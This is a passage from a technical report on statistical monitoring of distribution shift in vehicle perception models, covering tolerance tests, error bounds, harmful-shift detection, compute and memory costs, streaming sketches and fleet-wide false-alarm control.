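A short window of frames can't show that the true gap is within a small tolerance. With 64 recent frames, the two errors add up to 0.18, so even an observed gap of zero would not show that the true gap is below 0.10. With 1,000 frames and no change, the observed gap is typically about 0.03 and the upper limit about 0.09, just under 0.10. Collecting 1,000 frames takes 100 seconds at ten frames a second. The 90% confidence level applies only to independent frames and a single window, so correlated frames or repeated checks need wider intervals.

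### Tolerances for image features

*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to test whether the distributions of whole lists of features differ by more than a set tolerance. A permutation test would set the threshold too low, because shuffling the frames simulates two identical distributions, while the tolerance allows some difference. Permitted differences would then trigger alarms.

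The researchers also found that pairs of distributions with the same MMD can be very unequally easy to tell apart. They therefore divide by a term that depends on how concentrated each distribution is:

NAMMD = MMD² / (4 − s_P − s_Q)

Here s_P and s_Q are the average similarities between two frames from the same distribution, for a kernel with a maximum of 1. In the earlier glare example, MMD² was 0.40 and both averages were 0.57, so NAMMD is 0.40/2.86, or 0.14. With m frames in each sample, the monitor raises an alarm at the 5% level if the estimate exceeds

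ε + 1.645 σ / √m

where σ is the estimated spread. This threshold is an approximation for large, independent samples, and Zhou and colleagues leave dependent data to future work.

In one set of experiments, the true total variation distance was 0.3 and the tolerance was 0.1. The new test detected the excess in 93% of cases on average, compared with 80% for an older test. The new test's advantage over plain MMD was usually at most a few percentage points.

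The value of ε has no obvious physical meaning, so Zhou and colleagues suggest taking it from a pair of datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. If a detector still works well on images from a second camera, for example, the distance between the two cameras' images can serve as the tolerance. Engineers without such a pair can add noise to their own images until the change is no longer negligible. The researchers applied the test to four variants of the photo collection ImageNet, and the results agreed with the order of a classifier's accuracy losses, although the test used no labels and only 150 images per sample.

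*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) defines the distance using a small neural network trained to tell the samples apart, and sets the tolerance in the same units, so that the distance engineers specify matches the one the test can detect.

### From a distance to an error rate

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of inputs. With densities p and q, it is

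TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

Let r(x) be the expected loss on input x, a number between 0 and 1. For a loss that counts mistakes, r(x) is the chance that the model is wrong. If the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, so does r, and the change in the model's overall error is

R_Q − R_P = ∫ r(x) (q(x) − p(x)) dx

The worst case is a model that is always wrong on inputs that have become more common and always right on the others. The integral then equals the total variation distance, so

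|R_Q − R_P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The detector from the first example was right on 95% of day frames and 60% of night frames. When the share of night frames rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes, the total variation distance is 0.4. The bound therefore allows accuracy to fall by up to 40 percentage points, but accuracy actually falls by 14. If engineers knew that r(x) always lies between 5% and 40%, they could multiply 0.4 by the difference of 0.35 and get a bound of exactly 14 points. They seldom know such limits for every possible input.

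The bound doesn't cover concept shift. For the closed but unmarked runway, the total variation distance between the image distributions is 0, yet the error can rise to 1.

Total variation is also hard to estimate from images. Two samples of camera frames normally have no identical image in common, so a direct comparison gives a distance of 1 even if nothing has changed. The Wasserstein distance avoids this by taking into account how similar the images are, but it needs a smoothness condition. The expected loss must not change by more than K per unit of distance:

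|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′)

Under the closest possible pairing of reference and incoming inputs, the average distance within pairs is the Wasserstein distance W, and the loss within each pair differs by at most K times the pair's distance. Averaging over the pairs gives

|R_Q − R_P| ≤ K · W(P, Q)

For example, if the error rate changes by at most 0.3 percentage points per brightness level, the dusk shift of 30 levels can change it by at most 9 points.

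The condition is harder to satisfy than this example suggests. A classifier's loss can jump from 0 to 1 between two almost identical images on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so no finite K exists. A smoother loss, such as the squared error of the predicted probabilities, can have a finite K. But tiny changes to pixels can sharply alter a network's output, so K may be too large to give a useful bound. The brightness example avoids the jump by averaging the error over all frames of equal brightness. It assumes that the average error at each brightness stays the same, but fog can change that error without affecting brightness.

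### Why a small score distance doesn't limit errors

Monitors measure distances between scores, while the total variation bound requires a distance between images. Every set of scores, such as "brightness of 100 or less", corresponds to a set of images. The total variation distance between images takes the largest difference over all sets of images, so it is at least as large as any difference visible in the score:

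KS distance of the score ≤ TV of the score ≤ TV of the images

The change in error is also at most the total variation distance between the images. The score distance and the change in error therefore share an unknown upper bound, but neither limits the other. If an overturned truck appears in every incoming frame but brightness keeps its usual distribution, the KS distance is 0, yet the total variation distance between images can be 1 and the detector may miss the truck every time. Conversely, the large gap at dusk proves that the images have changed, but not that the detector makes more mistakes.

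Adding more scores raises the lower bound on the distance between images but never gives an upper bound. Features from the perception model's last layers determine its output but not the correct answer, so using them doesn't solve the problem. A new kind of object can produce nearly the same features as a familiar one, so the distance stays small even though the output is wrong.

The detector may be inaccurate even when the monitor raises no alarm. Engineers can test the detector on labelled data with known shifts and set the monitor's tolerance at the distance where accuracy becomes too low, but this links distance to accuracy only for the kinds of shift they tested.

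### Testing for a harmful shift

A more direct approach is to monitor the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the error by more than a tolerance ε, and benign otherwise. If R_S is the error on the original data and R_T the error in use, the hypotheses are

H₀: R_T ≤ R_S + ε

H₁: R_T > R_S + ε

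If the data keep changing, R_T is the average expected error since monitoring began, and H₀ states that this average never exceeds the limit.

Before deployment, engineers use labelled held-out data to compute an upper limit U on R_S, which fails with a probability of at most δ_S. During operation, the monitor updates a lower limit Lₜ on R_T after each labelled input. The probability that this lower limit is ever too high is at most δ_T. The alarm condition is

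Lₜ > U + ε

If H₀ is true, the monitor can raise an alarm only when at least one of the limits is wrong. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most δ_S + δ_T. This bound requires a bounded loss and independent inputs, but the input distribution may change in any way.

In simulations with 1,000 held-out points, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error, so with a measured error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would trigger once Lₜ passed 17.5%.

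Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They blurred some images, drew zigzags over others and displaced the digits in a third set. Only the displacement consistently triggered an alarm, although to a person it looks the least harmful of the three. They also tested a classifier that gives each small photograph a set of possible labels, designed to contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. When they added three strengths of fog to the photographs, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only the thickest consistently triggered an alarm.

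A running average reacts slowly after a long normal period. If a model's error rate is 10% for 10,000 inputs and 40% from then on, the average passes 15% only after another 2,000 inputs, and allowing for sampling error lengthens the delay. Engineers can avoid this by starting a new test at every input, as CUSUM does. The guarantee then covers only the average run length, which is at least 1/δ, where δ is the error probability of each test.

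### Estimating errors without labels

A car has no correct answers to feed into this test. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley et al., 2024) replaces them with the predictions of a second model, which is trained to estimate the size of the first model's error. These predictions can be poor, so the method uses them only to separate inputs with large errors from the rest. Engineers use labelled data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error that flags as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below, for example, 20% of all flags. The monitor then tracks the share of flagged inputs.

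The false alarm guarantee requires that inputs flagged despite a small error don't become more common in operation. Nobody can check this without labels. For example, fog might make the second model flag every frame even though the detector's error stays small. The condition also doesn't protect against missed alarms, since the second model may not flag an unfamiliar kind of error.

Amoukou and colleagues compared their method with simply averaging the predicted errors. The results below count a shift as harmful if the same kind of test would have raised an alarm with the true errors, or, for the census data, if the true error had risen:

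| Data | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tables with artificial shifts | Share of flagged inputs | 83% | 11% |
| Four tables with artificial shifts | Average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| US census, other states and years | Share of flagged inputs | 48% | 1.9% |
| US census, other states and years | Average predicted error | 1% | 19% |

On the census data, which had natural shifts, the better method still missed about half of the harmful shifts. The researchers also tested a classifier of face photographs that performs poorly on men with blond hair. When such photographs became more common, tracking the share of flagged inputs exposed the problem almost as early as tracking the true errors would have.

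### Combining a few true labels with many model-made ones

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, remove the untestable assumption by adding a small number of true labels. An auxiliary model labels all the other inputs. The monitor estimates the error from these model-made labels and corrects the estimate using the inputs for which it has both kinds of label:

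estimated error = η A + (B − η C)

A is the error rate on the unlabelled inputs, as judged by the auxiliary model. B is the true error rate on the labelled inputs, and C is the error rate on those same inputs as judged by the auxiliary model. The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on the auxiliary model.

With η = 1, suppose the auxiliary model disagrees with the detector on 12% of the unlabelled frames. On the labelled frames, it disagrees on 14%, but the detector is wrong on 18%. The auxiliary model therefore underestimates the error by 4 points, and adding these to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%. On average the correction is exact, however bad the auxiliary model is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution. A fleet operator would therefore have to choose the frames for labelling at random, because the estimate would be too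 high if cars uploaded only difficult frames.

A bad auxiliary model makes the estimate less precise. With one labelled input for every 15 unlabelled ones, and true and auxiliary error rates of 20% each, using only the true label gives a variance of 0.16. If the two kinds of error have a correlation of 0.8, the combined estimate with η = 1 has a variance of about 0.075, but with a correlation of 0.3 the variance rises to 0.23. The program therefore uses earlier data to adjust η, where η = 0 means that it uses only true labels.

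The hypotheses, the alarm rule and the limit of δ_S + δ_T on the chance of ever raising a false alarm are the same as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set this limit at 25%, which is high for a vehicle, and supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs per time step. They gradually added noise to small photographs until the classifier's average error passed the permitted level at step 600. With a much larger network as the auxiliary model, the new method raised an alarm about 160 steps later. The test that used only true labels took about 200 steps, so the model-made labels shortened the delay by about 40. A method without labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

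Even without a second network, the classifier's own probabilities brought the alarm forward, from step 790 to 760 in a test with a squared loss. For a question-answering language model, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. Better auxiliary models reduced the delay further, with the alarm at about step 450 for the strongest and 509 for the weakest.

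### Predicting safety violations directly

A wrong output doesn't always endanger the vehicle. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) therefore propose predicting violations of a safety rule, regardless of the input distribution. In their simulation of a cart balancing a pole, changes in gravity, pole length and pole mass often made the cart's movements very unlike those in training, yet the controller kept the pole upright in many of these cases.

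The monitor expresses the safety rule as a safety value, which is positive when the system is safe. For a small simulated racing car, this value is the shortest distance to any obstacle over the next five time steps, minus a required clearance of 0.3 metres. A network predicts the car's next five positions from its last five. If the shortest predicted distance is 0.5 metres, the safety value is 0.2 metres. The monitor raises an alarm if the safety value is below a margin C, which allows for prediction errors.

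After five steps, the monitor can compare the prediction with what happened and adjust the margin. It does so through an error level δₜ, where a lower level means a larger margin:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ (δ − eₜ)

The value eₜ is 1 if the margin was too small (a failure) and 0 otherwise (a success). With the paper's settings of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance when one margin in ten fails, so the long-run share of failures approaches 10% for any sequence of data.

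This guarantee is weak for short drives. After T steps, the share of failures can be as high as 10% plus 21/T, which is about 20% for 200 steps and 10.2% for 10,000. The guarantee is also only for an average, so the failures may cluster where driving is hardest. In the experiments, the share of safe steps dropped suddenly in places such as sharp corners.

Lin and colleagues also retrained the network on situations it had predicted badly. The table shows results for the small car with 5 of its 21 lidar beams missing, and for a race car that met up to five other vehicles after training with only one. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms followed by a violation. The monitor could give at most five steps of warning.

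| Method | Missing beams: recall | Precision | Warning, steps | More vehicles: recall | Precision | Warning, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.9 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
| Margin for a bounded shift | 0.45 | 0.87 | 2.8 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.1 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.9 |
| Adaptive margin and retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.8 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.9 |

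The adaptive margin alone was enough when there were more vehicles, but when beams were missing, most of the improvement came from retraining. High recall also came with false alarms, which made up about four in ten alarms when there were more vehicles.

To guarantee that at most 10% of its margins are too small, the method that assumes a bounded shift requires the distribution of prediction errors to move by less than 0.1 in total variation distance. The measured shift exceeded 0.1 in every altered setting, so the guarantee did not apply.

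Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the positions of the vehicle and all obstacles without error. In a real car, a perception model supplies some of this information. If the model misses a pedestrian, the monitor computes the clearance to the nearest obstacle the model found, and the check five steps later can repeat the mistake.

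## Computing, memory and data costs on one device and across a fleet

A monitor usually shares a small computer with the perception model it checks. It needs computing time to score each frame and run the test, memory to store the reference, and enough frames to fill a window. Engineers can often cut the computing time and memory by a factor of ten or more, but the wait for frames depends on the frame rate and the window's length.

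### The time available

At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33.3 milliseconds, and the perception model may need most of that time. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports that a network that detects damaged buildings took 25.6 milliseconds per image on a Jetson AGX Orin, an Nvidia embedded computer. That would leave about 7.7 milliseconds per frame for a monitor on the same processor. A more robust version of the network took 38.8 milliseconds, which is longer than the time between frames even without a monitor.

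A window of 64 frames takes 2.1 seconds to fill, during which a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels 64 metres. If the test then takes 10 milliseconds, the car travels another 30 centimetres. Making the test ten times faster would save 27 centimetres, while halving the window would save 32 metres. A faster test is therefore useful mainly because it leaves more computing time for the perception model.

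### Measured speeds

In their November 2026 study of aerial images, Almansour and Tonguz compared three open-source libraries: Alibi Detect, NannyML and PyTorch-OOD. They tried to detect a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 84.4%.

Scoring an image took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds, or at most 11% of the time available for each frame at 30 frames a second. However, the scores were of little use. The threshold that caught 95% of the images from the second collection also flagged at least 83% of the ordinary images, compared with 95% for a random score. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 83% means about 25 false alarms a second.

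The fast score hardly separated the two collections. Tests on windows of images were more useful, but even the best one needed 16 images, which take about half a second to arrive, in which time the vehicle travels 16 metres.

Almansour and Tonguz measured these times on a Tesla T4, a data-centre graphics processor, and left out the time to compute the features. A drone's computer would probably take longer for both steps.

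In *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025) measured a monitor on the Jetson Nano, a small embedded board. Like the monitor of Ramakrishna and colleagues, it uses the latent variables of an autoencoder to identify the cause of an alarm. To make the monitor smaller, they trained a "student" encoder with fewer neurons to reproduce the original encoder's output. Extra training conditions kept the response to rain, for example, in the same latent variables. They ran the monitor on the board's four CPU cores because another model might occupy the graphics processor.

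| Encoder | Time per image | Size | AUROC for rain | AUROC for background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 131.83 ms | 12.4 MB | 97% | 88% |
| Half the neurons in each layer | 54.33 ms | 4.37 MB | about 86% | about 80% |

The original monitor can process about 7 frames a second and the smaller version about 18, so neither could score every frame from a camera running at 30 frames a second. The smaller version was also clearly worse at recognising unfamiliar rain.

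Microcontrollers are even more limited. *Online Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in IoT under Data Distribution Shifts* (2026) assumes that a small connected device has too little memory to detect a shift. The device sends its data to a server, which updates the model. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on microcontrollers that learn after deployment and finds a persistent gap between benchmarks and real deployments.

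### Reusing the perception model's features

A separate encoder is expensive because it processes the whole image a second time. The perception model has already computed features for the same image, so a monitor that uses them only has to compare them with the reference. The cost then depends on the comparison. These figures assume 2,048 features, 10,000 reference images and four bytes per number:

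| Comparison | Multiplications or comparisons per frame | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Activation box | 4,096 | 16 kB |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.2 million | 17 MB |
| Nearest neighbour, full search | 20 million | 82 MB |

Engineers can reduce the computation and memory needed for the last two by combining the 2,048 features into 64. The conversion takes about 131,000 multiplications. A nearest-neighbour search then takes another 640,000, and its reference data takes 2.6 MB. Engineers have to recompute the alarm threshold from held-out images converted the same way to keep the false alarm rate correct. The conversion also discards some information, and the monitor can't detect a change that affects only that information, whatever the threshold.

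### Histograms

A KS test on a single score needs 40 kB for 10,000 reference values. Testing each of 2,048 features separately would take 82 MB.

A histogram reduces the memory needed a hundredfold. Engineers divide the reference scores into 100 bins that each contain 1% of them and store only the boundaries, which take about 400 bytes for each monitored score, or 0.8 MB for all the features. When a frame arrives, the monitor finds the bin for each new score with about seven comparisons and adds one to that bin's count. It then computes the gap between the cumulative curves of the reference and new scores at the boundaries.

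The true gap may be larger between two bin boundaries, but by at most 0.01, the share of the reference in one bin. Because the histogram never overstates the gap, the usual KS threshold causes no extra false alarms. A deviation bound, however, must add 0.01 to the measured gap before adding the sampling error, so a measured gap of 0.10 counts as up to 0.11.

### Quantile sketches

Engineers may not know in advance which bin boundaries will suit the data. A quantile sketch is a small summary that adapts to the scores it receives and can estimate what share of them lies below any value. *Optimal Quantile Approximation in Streams* (2016) introduced KLL, a widely used version.

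KLL keeps scores on several levels. A score on the lowest level represents one frame, and the number of frames per score doubles with each level. When a level is too full, the program sorts its scores, moves every second one up a level and discards the rest. It chooses at random whether to start with the first or the second score.

To merge two sketches, the program combines the levels with equal weights and then thins out any that are too full. Suppose two vehicles have each summarised the brightness of six frames, and the lowest level can hold three scores:

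| Sketch | Each score represents one frame | Each score represents two frames |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 90, 118 | 100, 130 |
| Vehicle B | 84, 121 | 95, 112 |
| Combined | 84, 90, 118, 121 | 95, 100, 112, 130 |
| After thinning out | None | 90, 95, 100, 112, 121, 130 |

Six scores now represent all 12 frames. The last step changed the sketch's count of frames with a brightness of 118 or less from 9 to 8. If the coin toss had gone the other way, the sketch would have kept 84 and 118, and the count would have been 10. The errors are therefore zero on average, and in a large sketch many of them cancel out.

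A random sample needs about 18,400 scores, or 74 kB, to estimate the share of scores below every threshold to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, according to the DKW inequality. A sketch can reach similar accuracy with a few hundred values, or about 2 kB. Halving the error quadruples the size of the random sample but only about doubles the size of the sketch. *Streaming Quantiles Algorithms with Small Space and Update Time* (2019) describes changes to the KLL sketch that made it roughly twice as accurate in practice.

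Unlike a histogram with bins based on the reference, a sketch can overstate a gap as well as understate it. If the sketches of the reference and the window can each be off by 0.01, engineers have to raise the KS threshold by 0.02 to keep the same false alarm rate. For a window of 1,024 independent frames, the threshold rises from 0.045 to 0.065, so brightness has to shift by about 3 levels instead of 2 to reach it. A window of 64 frames is small enough to store in full, so only the reference sketch adds error, and the threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.18.

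### Updating a KS test instead of repeating it

An incremental KS test avoids going through all 10,064 scores again whenever a frame arrives. It keeps the 10,000 reference scores and the 64 recent scores in one sorted list, where each recent score counts as +1/64 and each reference score as −1/10,000. Adding these values from the lowest score upwards gives the gap between the two cumulative distribution curves at every point.

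When a frame arrives, one score enters the window and another leaves. The program stores the list of scores as a tree, and each branch holds its total and its highest and lowest running totals. The program updates only the branches above the changed scores, which takes about 14 steps per score. The result is exact, so the critical value for a single test doesn't change.

Testing after every frame means 108,000 tests an hour instead of 1,690. If engineers use a Bonferroni correction to limit false alarms to one an hour, the critical gap rises from 0.25 to 0.31. The correction is stricter than necessary because overlapping windows give similar results.

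*Testing Identity of Distributions under Kolmogorov Distance in Polylogarithmic Space* (2024) describes a version for devices with little memory. This version estimates the KS gap from any quantile sketch and also updates the estimate in logarithmic time.

Splitting the stream into separate chunks and averaging their KS results also saves memory, but short chunks make the test less sensitive. In a difficult case in *A Stream-Suitable Kolmogorov-Smirnov-Type Test for Big Data Analysis* (2017), the test detected the difference 19 times with chunks of 100 values and 100 times with chunks of 1,000, but the longer chunks took about six times as much computing time.

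Testing two scores together takes more computation than testing one. According to *Efficient and Stable Multi-Dimensional Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance* (2025), calculating this distance exactly for n frames takes time proportional to n², while approximating it takes time proportional to n log n. For 10,000 frames, that is about 100 million steps compared with 130,000, ignoring constant factors.

### Random features for the maximum mean discrepancy

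The MMD is more expensive because it compares frames in pairs. With 2,048 features, comparing one new frame with 10,000 reference frames takes 20 million multiplications and 82 MB. Random features replace the pairs with averages. For kernels such as the Gaussian, the similarity of two frames is approximately

k(x, y) ≈ (1/r) Σⱼ cos( ωⱼ · (x − y) )

where the program draws the r lists of numbers ωⱼ at random once and then keeps them. Since cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, the program can compute a sine and a cosine for each frame and each ωⱼ without knowing the other frame. Every frame becomes a list z of 2r numbers, scaled by 1/√r, and the MMD is approximately the distance between two average lists:

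MMD ≈ ‖ average z of recent frames − average z of reference frames ‖

With 1,000 random features, the reference shrinks to 2,000 numbers, or 8 kB. The monitor also stores the ωⱼ, which take 8 MB. Each frame needs about 2 million multiplications, a tenth as many as the exact calculation, and this number stays the same if the reference grows.

With 1,000 random features, the typical error in the similarity of two frames is at most about 0.02, and halving that error takes four times as many features. If engineers set the threshold from held-out windows using the same random features, the threshold already accounts for this error. If they instead set a tolerance for the exact MMD, they have to add a margin for the error.

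*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* shows how much this can save on large datasets. Its experiments used an e-commerce table of 137.5 million rows, and the times below are for one comparison:

| Test | Recent rows compared | Time |
|---|---|---|
| KS test on each column | 20,000 | 0.07 s |
| Exact MMD | 3,000 | 36.2 s |
| MMD with 200 random features | About 2.75 million | 2.68 s |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | About 2.75 million | 5.50 s |

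The comparison somewhat favours the random-features test, because it ran on a cluster and used a fixed threshold, while the exact MMD test ran on one machine and included 200 random shuffles. Still, the random-features test handled about 900 times as many rows in less than a tenth of the time. On data with large planted changes, it raised an alarm in 80.4% of the altered sections and 3.2% of the unaltered ones.

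The KS test was the fastest but raised an alarm in every section, altered or not. Some columns in the table resemble identification numbers, and the researchers took the first rows of each section instead of a random sample. The values in these columns therefore differed between any two sections. A frame counter, clock or odometer would cause the same problem in a car, so engineers have to leave such values out of a drift test.

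### Detectors with nearly constant cost

Random features also reduce the computing and memory needed to look for a change at any time in a long stream. The method in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun, 2025) keeps summaries of groups of frames whose sizes are powers of two, and merges two groups when they have the same size by adding their lists and counts. After an hour at 30 frames a second, about 17 summaries cover all 108,000 frames and take about 136 kB with 1,000 random features. By comparison, the computing time of Liu and colleagues' portfolio test grows faster than the square of the number of frames.

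After each frame, the program compares the most recent a frames with the b frames before them, for several values of a. It raises an alarm if

√( ab/(a + b) ) · MMD > √2 + √( 2 ln(4γ log₂(2γ)) )

where γ is the required average number of frames before a false alarm. For one false alarm an hour, γ is 108,000 and the right-hand side is 7.04. In the earlier glare example, the MMD was √0.40, or 0.63. After a long normal period, the last 64 frames give only about 5.1, but the last 128 give 7.1 and trigger an alarm after 4.3 seconds.

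If frames are independent, the false alarm guarantee holds for any number of random features, so using too few can delay detection but can't add false alarms. The method compares the stream with its own past, so it can't detect a deviation from the training data that was present from the start.

OKAFF, the detector in *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (Jiang and Bodenham, 2026), stores only a weighted average of past frames and a few lists needed to update it. It reduces the weight of old frames when new ones look different. The computation per frame does not grow over time. Increasing the number of random features from 500 to 5,000 shortened the detection delay only slightly.

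A detector that runs quickly can still be slow to detect a shift. Of six detectors compared, OKAFF and the older NEWMA had the shortest running times. After a shift of one standard deviation in all 20 features of a simulated stream, OKAFF took an average of 9 inputs to raise an alarm and NEWMA took 764. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun's detector took 4 inputs but needed somewhat more computing time. Jiang and Bodenham, who ran this test, used adaptive thresholds, which may have suited some detectors better than others.

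### Checking fewer frames

Checking every tenth frame cuts the computation for scoring by 90%. It loses little precision because neighbouring video frames contain much of the same information. If frames were independent, a window would take ten times as long to fill. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.9 between successive frames, 1,024 frames were worth about 54 independent ones. Every tenth frame from the same stretch gives 102 frames, which are worth about 49. The sampling error, and with it the threshold, grows by only about 4%. The main drawback is that the monitor can miss a fault lasting less than a third of a second.

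*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) tested much sparser sampling on a simulated stream, with a model that adapted after its monitor detected a change. The model took an average of 128 to 155 steps to recover from a change when the monitor's test martingale received every score, and 162 to 198 steps when it received only every 96th score. Recovery took at most 44% longer with the sparser sampling, but the model's final error roughly doubled. The study used only three random runs, and the recovery times include the time the model needed to adapt.

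### Data from a million vehicles

A fleet operator has to decide what each vehicle should send. Suppose a million vehicles each drive for one hour a day with one camera at 30 frames a second. Each records 108,000 frames a day. The table assumes 500 kB for a compressed image, 50 bytes for a log entry and 2 kB for the sketch of one score:

| Data sent each day | Per vehicle | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
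| Every image | 54 GB | 54 million GB |
| 1% of the images | 540 MB | 540,000 GB |
| A log entry for every frame | 5.4 MB | 5,400 GB |
| Sketches of four scores for every minute | 480 kB | 480 GB |
| Sketches of four scores for the whole day | 8 kB | 8 GB |

The images take almost seven million times as much data as the daily sketches. The sketches can show that the fleet's images have become darker, but not why, so the operator still needs some images. Requesting 100 images from each of 1,000 randomly chosen vehicles would add 50 GB.

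In *Nazar*, Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023) designed a system for phones and other mobile devices. After each prediction, the device checks whether the model's confidence is below 0.9 and sends the result to a server in a log entry, with details such as the time, place and device. By default, it also uploads 1% of the images. A KS test on batches of more than four predictions was slightly more accurate, but they chose to check each prediction separately, partly to avoid deciding how long to wait for a batch.

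This design suits an app that classifies an occasional photo better than it suits a video camera. A million cars would produce an average of 1.25 million log entries a second, about ten times the 120,000 that Hao and colleagues say their database supports, so cars would have to count their entries and send only the totals.

Sending updates to the vehicles also uses data. A new 92 MB model sent to a million vehicles takes 92,000 GB. Nazar updates only one type of layer, which takes 0.4 MB per device, or 400 GB for the fleet. Sending the monitor's reference data to the same fleet would take 82,000 GB as 10,000 full feature vectors, or about 800 GB as a 100-bin histogram of each feature.

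Merging a million sketches can increase their error. *Optimal quantile estimation* (2024) calls a sketch fully mergeable if two sketches with the same error can be merged without increasing that error. KLL has a fully mergeable mode, but its most compact version isn't. Merging a million sketches in pairs takes 20 rounds. If engineers merge them by reading estimates from each sketch, an extra error of one percentage point per round could add up to 20 percentage points. Histograms with the same bin boundaries avoid this problem because their counts can be added exactly.

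### False alarms across the fleet

A false-alarm limit that seems strict for one vehicle can still allow many false alarms across a fleet. If each of a million vehicles has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the operator can expect up to 10,000 false alarms, or about three a day over ten years. If the vehicles restart the test on every drive and make two drives a day, the operator can expect up to 20,000 false alarms a day under the same 1% limit.

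A Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false alarm across a fleet of one million vehicles to 1% by limiting each vehicle's chance to 1 in 100 million. This raises a test martingale's alarm threshold from 100 to 100 million. If the martingale grows by 10% per frame after a change, it takes 194 frames instead of 49 to reach the threshold, or 6.5 seconds instead of 1.6 at 30 frames per second.

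An operator who can inspect some vehicles may accept a few false alarms among many correct ones. False-discovery control limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all N vehicles from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

kth-smallest p-value ≤ kq / N

where q is the permitted share, and then flags the k vehicles with the smallest p-values. Suppose q is 10%, and 200 of a million vehicles have faulty cameras and p-values near zero. The procedure flags p-values up to about 0.000022, which adds about 22 healthy vehicles. About 10% of the 222 alarms are then false. A Bonferroni correction that allows a 10% chance of any false alarm would flag only p-values up to 0.0000001, so it could miss more of the faulty cameras.

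This procedure can be useless if the reference set is too small. With 10,000 reference scores, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than about 0.0001, so the procedure could flag vehicles only if about 1,000 of them had this smallest value at the same time.

The guarantee holds for independent p-values and some kinds of dependence. The p-values may be dependent because all vehicles may use the same reference and thousands may drive through the same snowstorm. The e-BH variant works with any dependence and uses the wealth of test martingales instead of p-values. At a fixed time, such as the end of each day, it flags the k vehicles with the most wealth if each has at least N/(qk). Flagging 200 vehicles requires each to have a wealth of at least 50,000, which takes 114 frames at 10% growth per frame.

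### What pooling can hide

An operator can also merge all the data and run a single test, which causes far fewer false alarms and can detect changes too small to notice in one vehicle. With one independent frame from each of a million vehicles and an equally large reference, the critical KS gap at the 5% level is about 0.002, so the test can detect a brightness shift of 0.1 levels. With only 10,000 reference scores, the critical gap is about 0.014, no matter how many vehicles contribute.

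But suppose the lenses of 50 vehicles have fogged so badly that their brightness no longer overlaps with the reference at all. Since these vehicles supply 0.005% of the data, the fault can increase the pooled gap by at most 0.00005. About 14,000 vehicles would need the same fault to produce a gap of 0.014. Similarly, in the e-commerce experiments, neither the random-feature MMD nor the Wasserstein distance reliably detected the planted change when it altered at most 0.57% of the labels.

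Testing smaller groups makes such faults easier to find. If the 50 vehicles belong to a batch of 500 with the same camera, the gap can reach 0.10. One independent frame from each of the 500 gives a critical value of 0.06, so a test on this batch could detect the fault. But each additional group tested uses part of the false alarm allowance.

Nazar looks for suitable groups automatically. In one example log of five entries, both entries with snow have an alarm, compared with one of the three from clear days. An alarm is therefore three times as likely in snow, so Nazar ranks snow as the leading cause. It then treats the alarms in snow as explained and checks whether other possible causes, such as being in New York, still stand out. This also reduces the effect of single false alarms, which are common because the confidence check is noisy.

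Nazar's search can find a cause only if the log records it. Hao and colleagues give the example of lenses from one manufacturer that distort images. If the log doesn't record the manufacturer, Nazar may group the alarms by phone model or place instead, and engineers have to find the real cause themselves. By default, Nazar also ignores any cause that accounts for less than 1% of log entries. In a fleet of a million equally active vehicles, it would therefore ignore a fault that affects fewer than 10,000 of them, even if the log recorded the cause.

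An operator can avoid this by comparing each vehicle with its own past or with others on the same roads. A camera whose images are 30 levels darker than its neighbours' then stands out in a fleet of any size. For this, the operator has to keep each vehicle's sketches after merging them. At 8 kB a day per vehicle, a million vehicles would add about 2,900 GB a year, much less than the images from a single vehicle over the same period.

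## Combining monitors and acting on an alarm

A vehicle can run several monitors at once. Engineers then have to decide the order of the checks and what the vehicle does when one raises an alarm. The response has to suit the cause of the alarm and come early enough to help.

### The order of the checks

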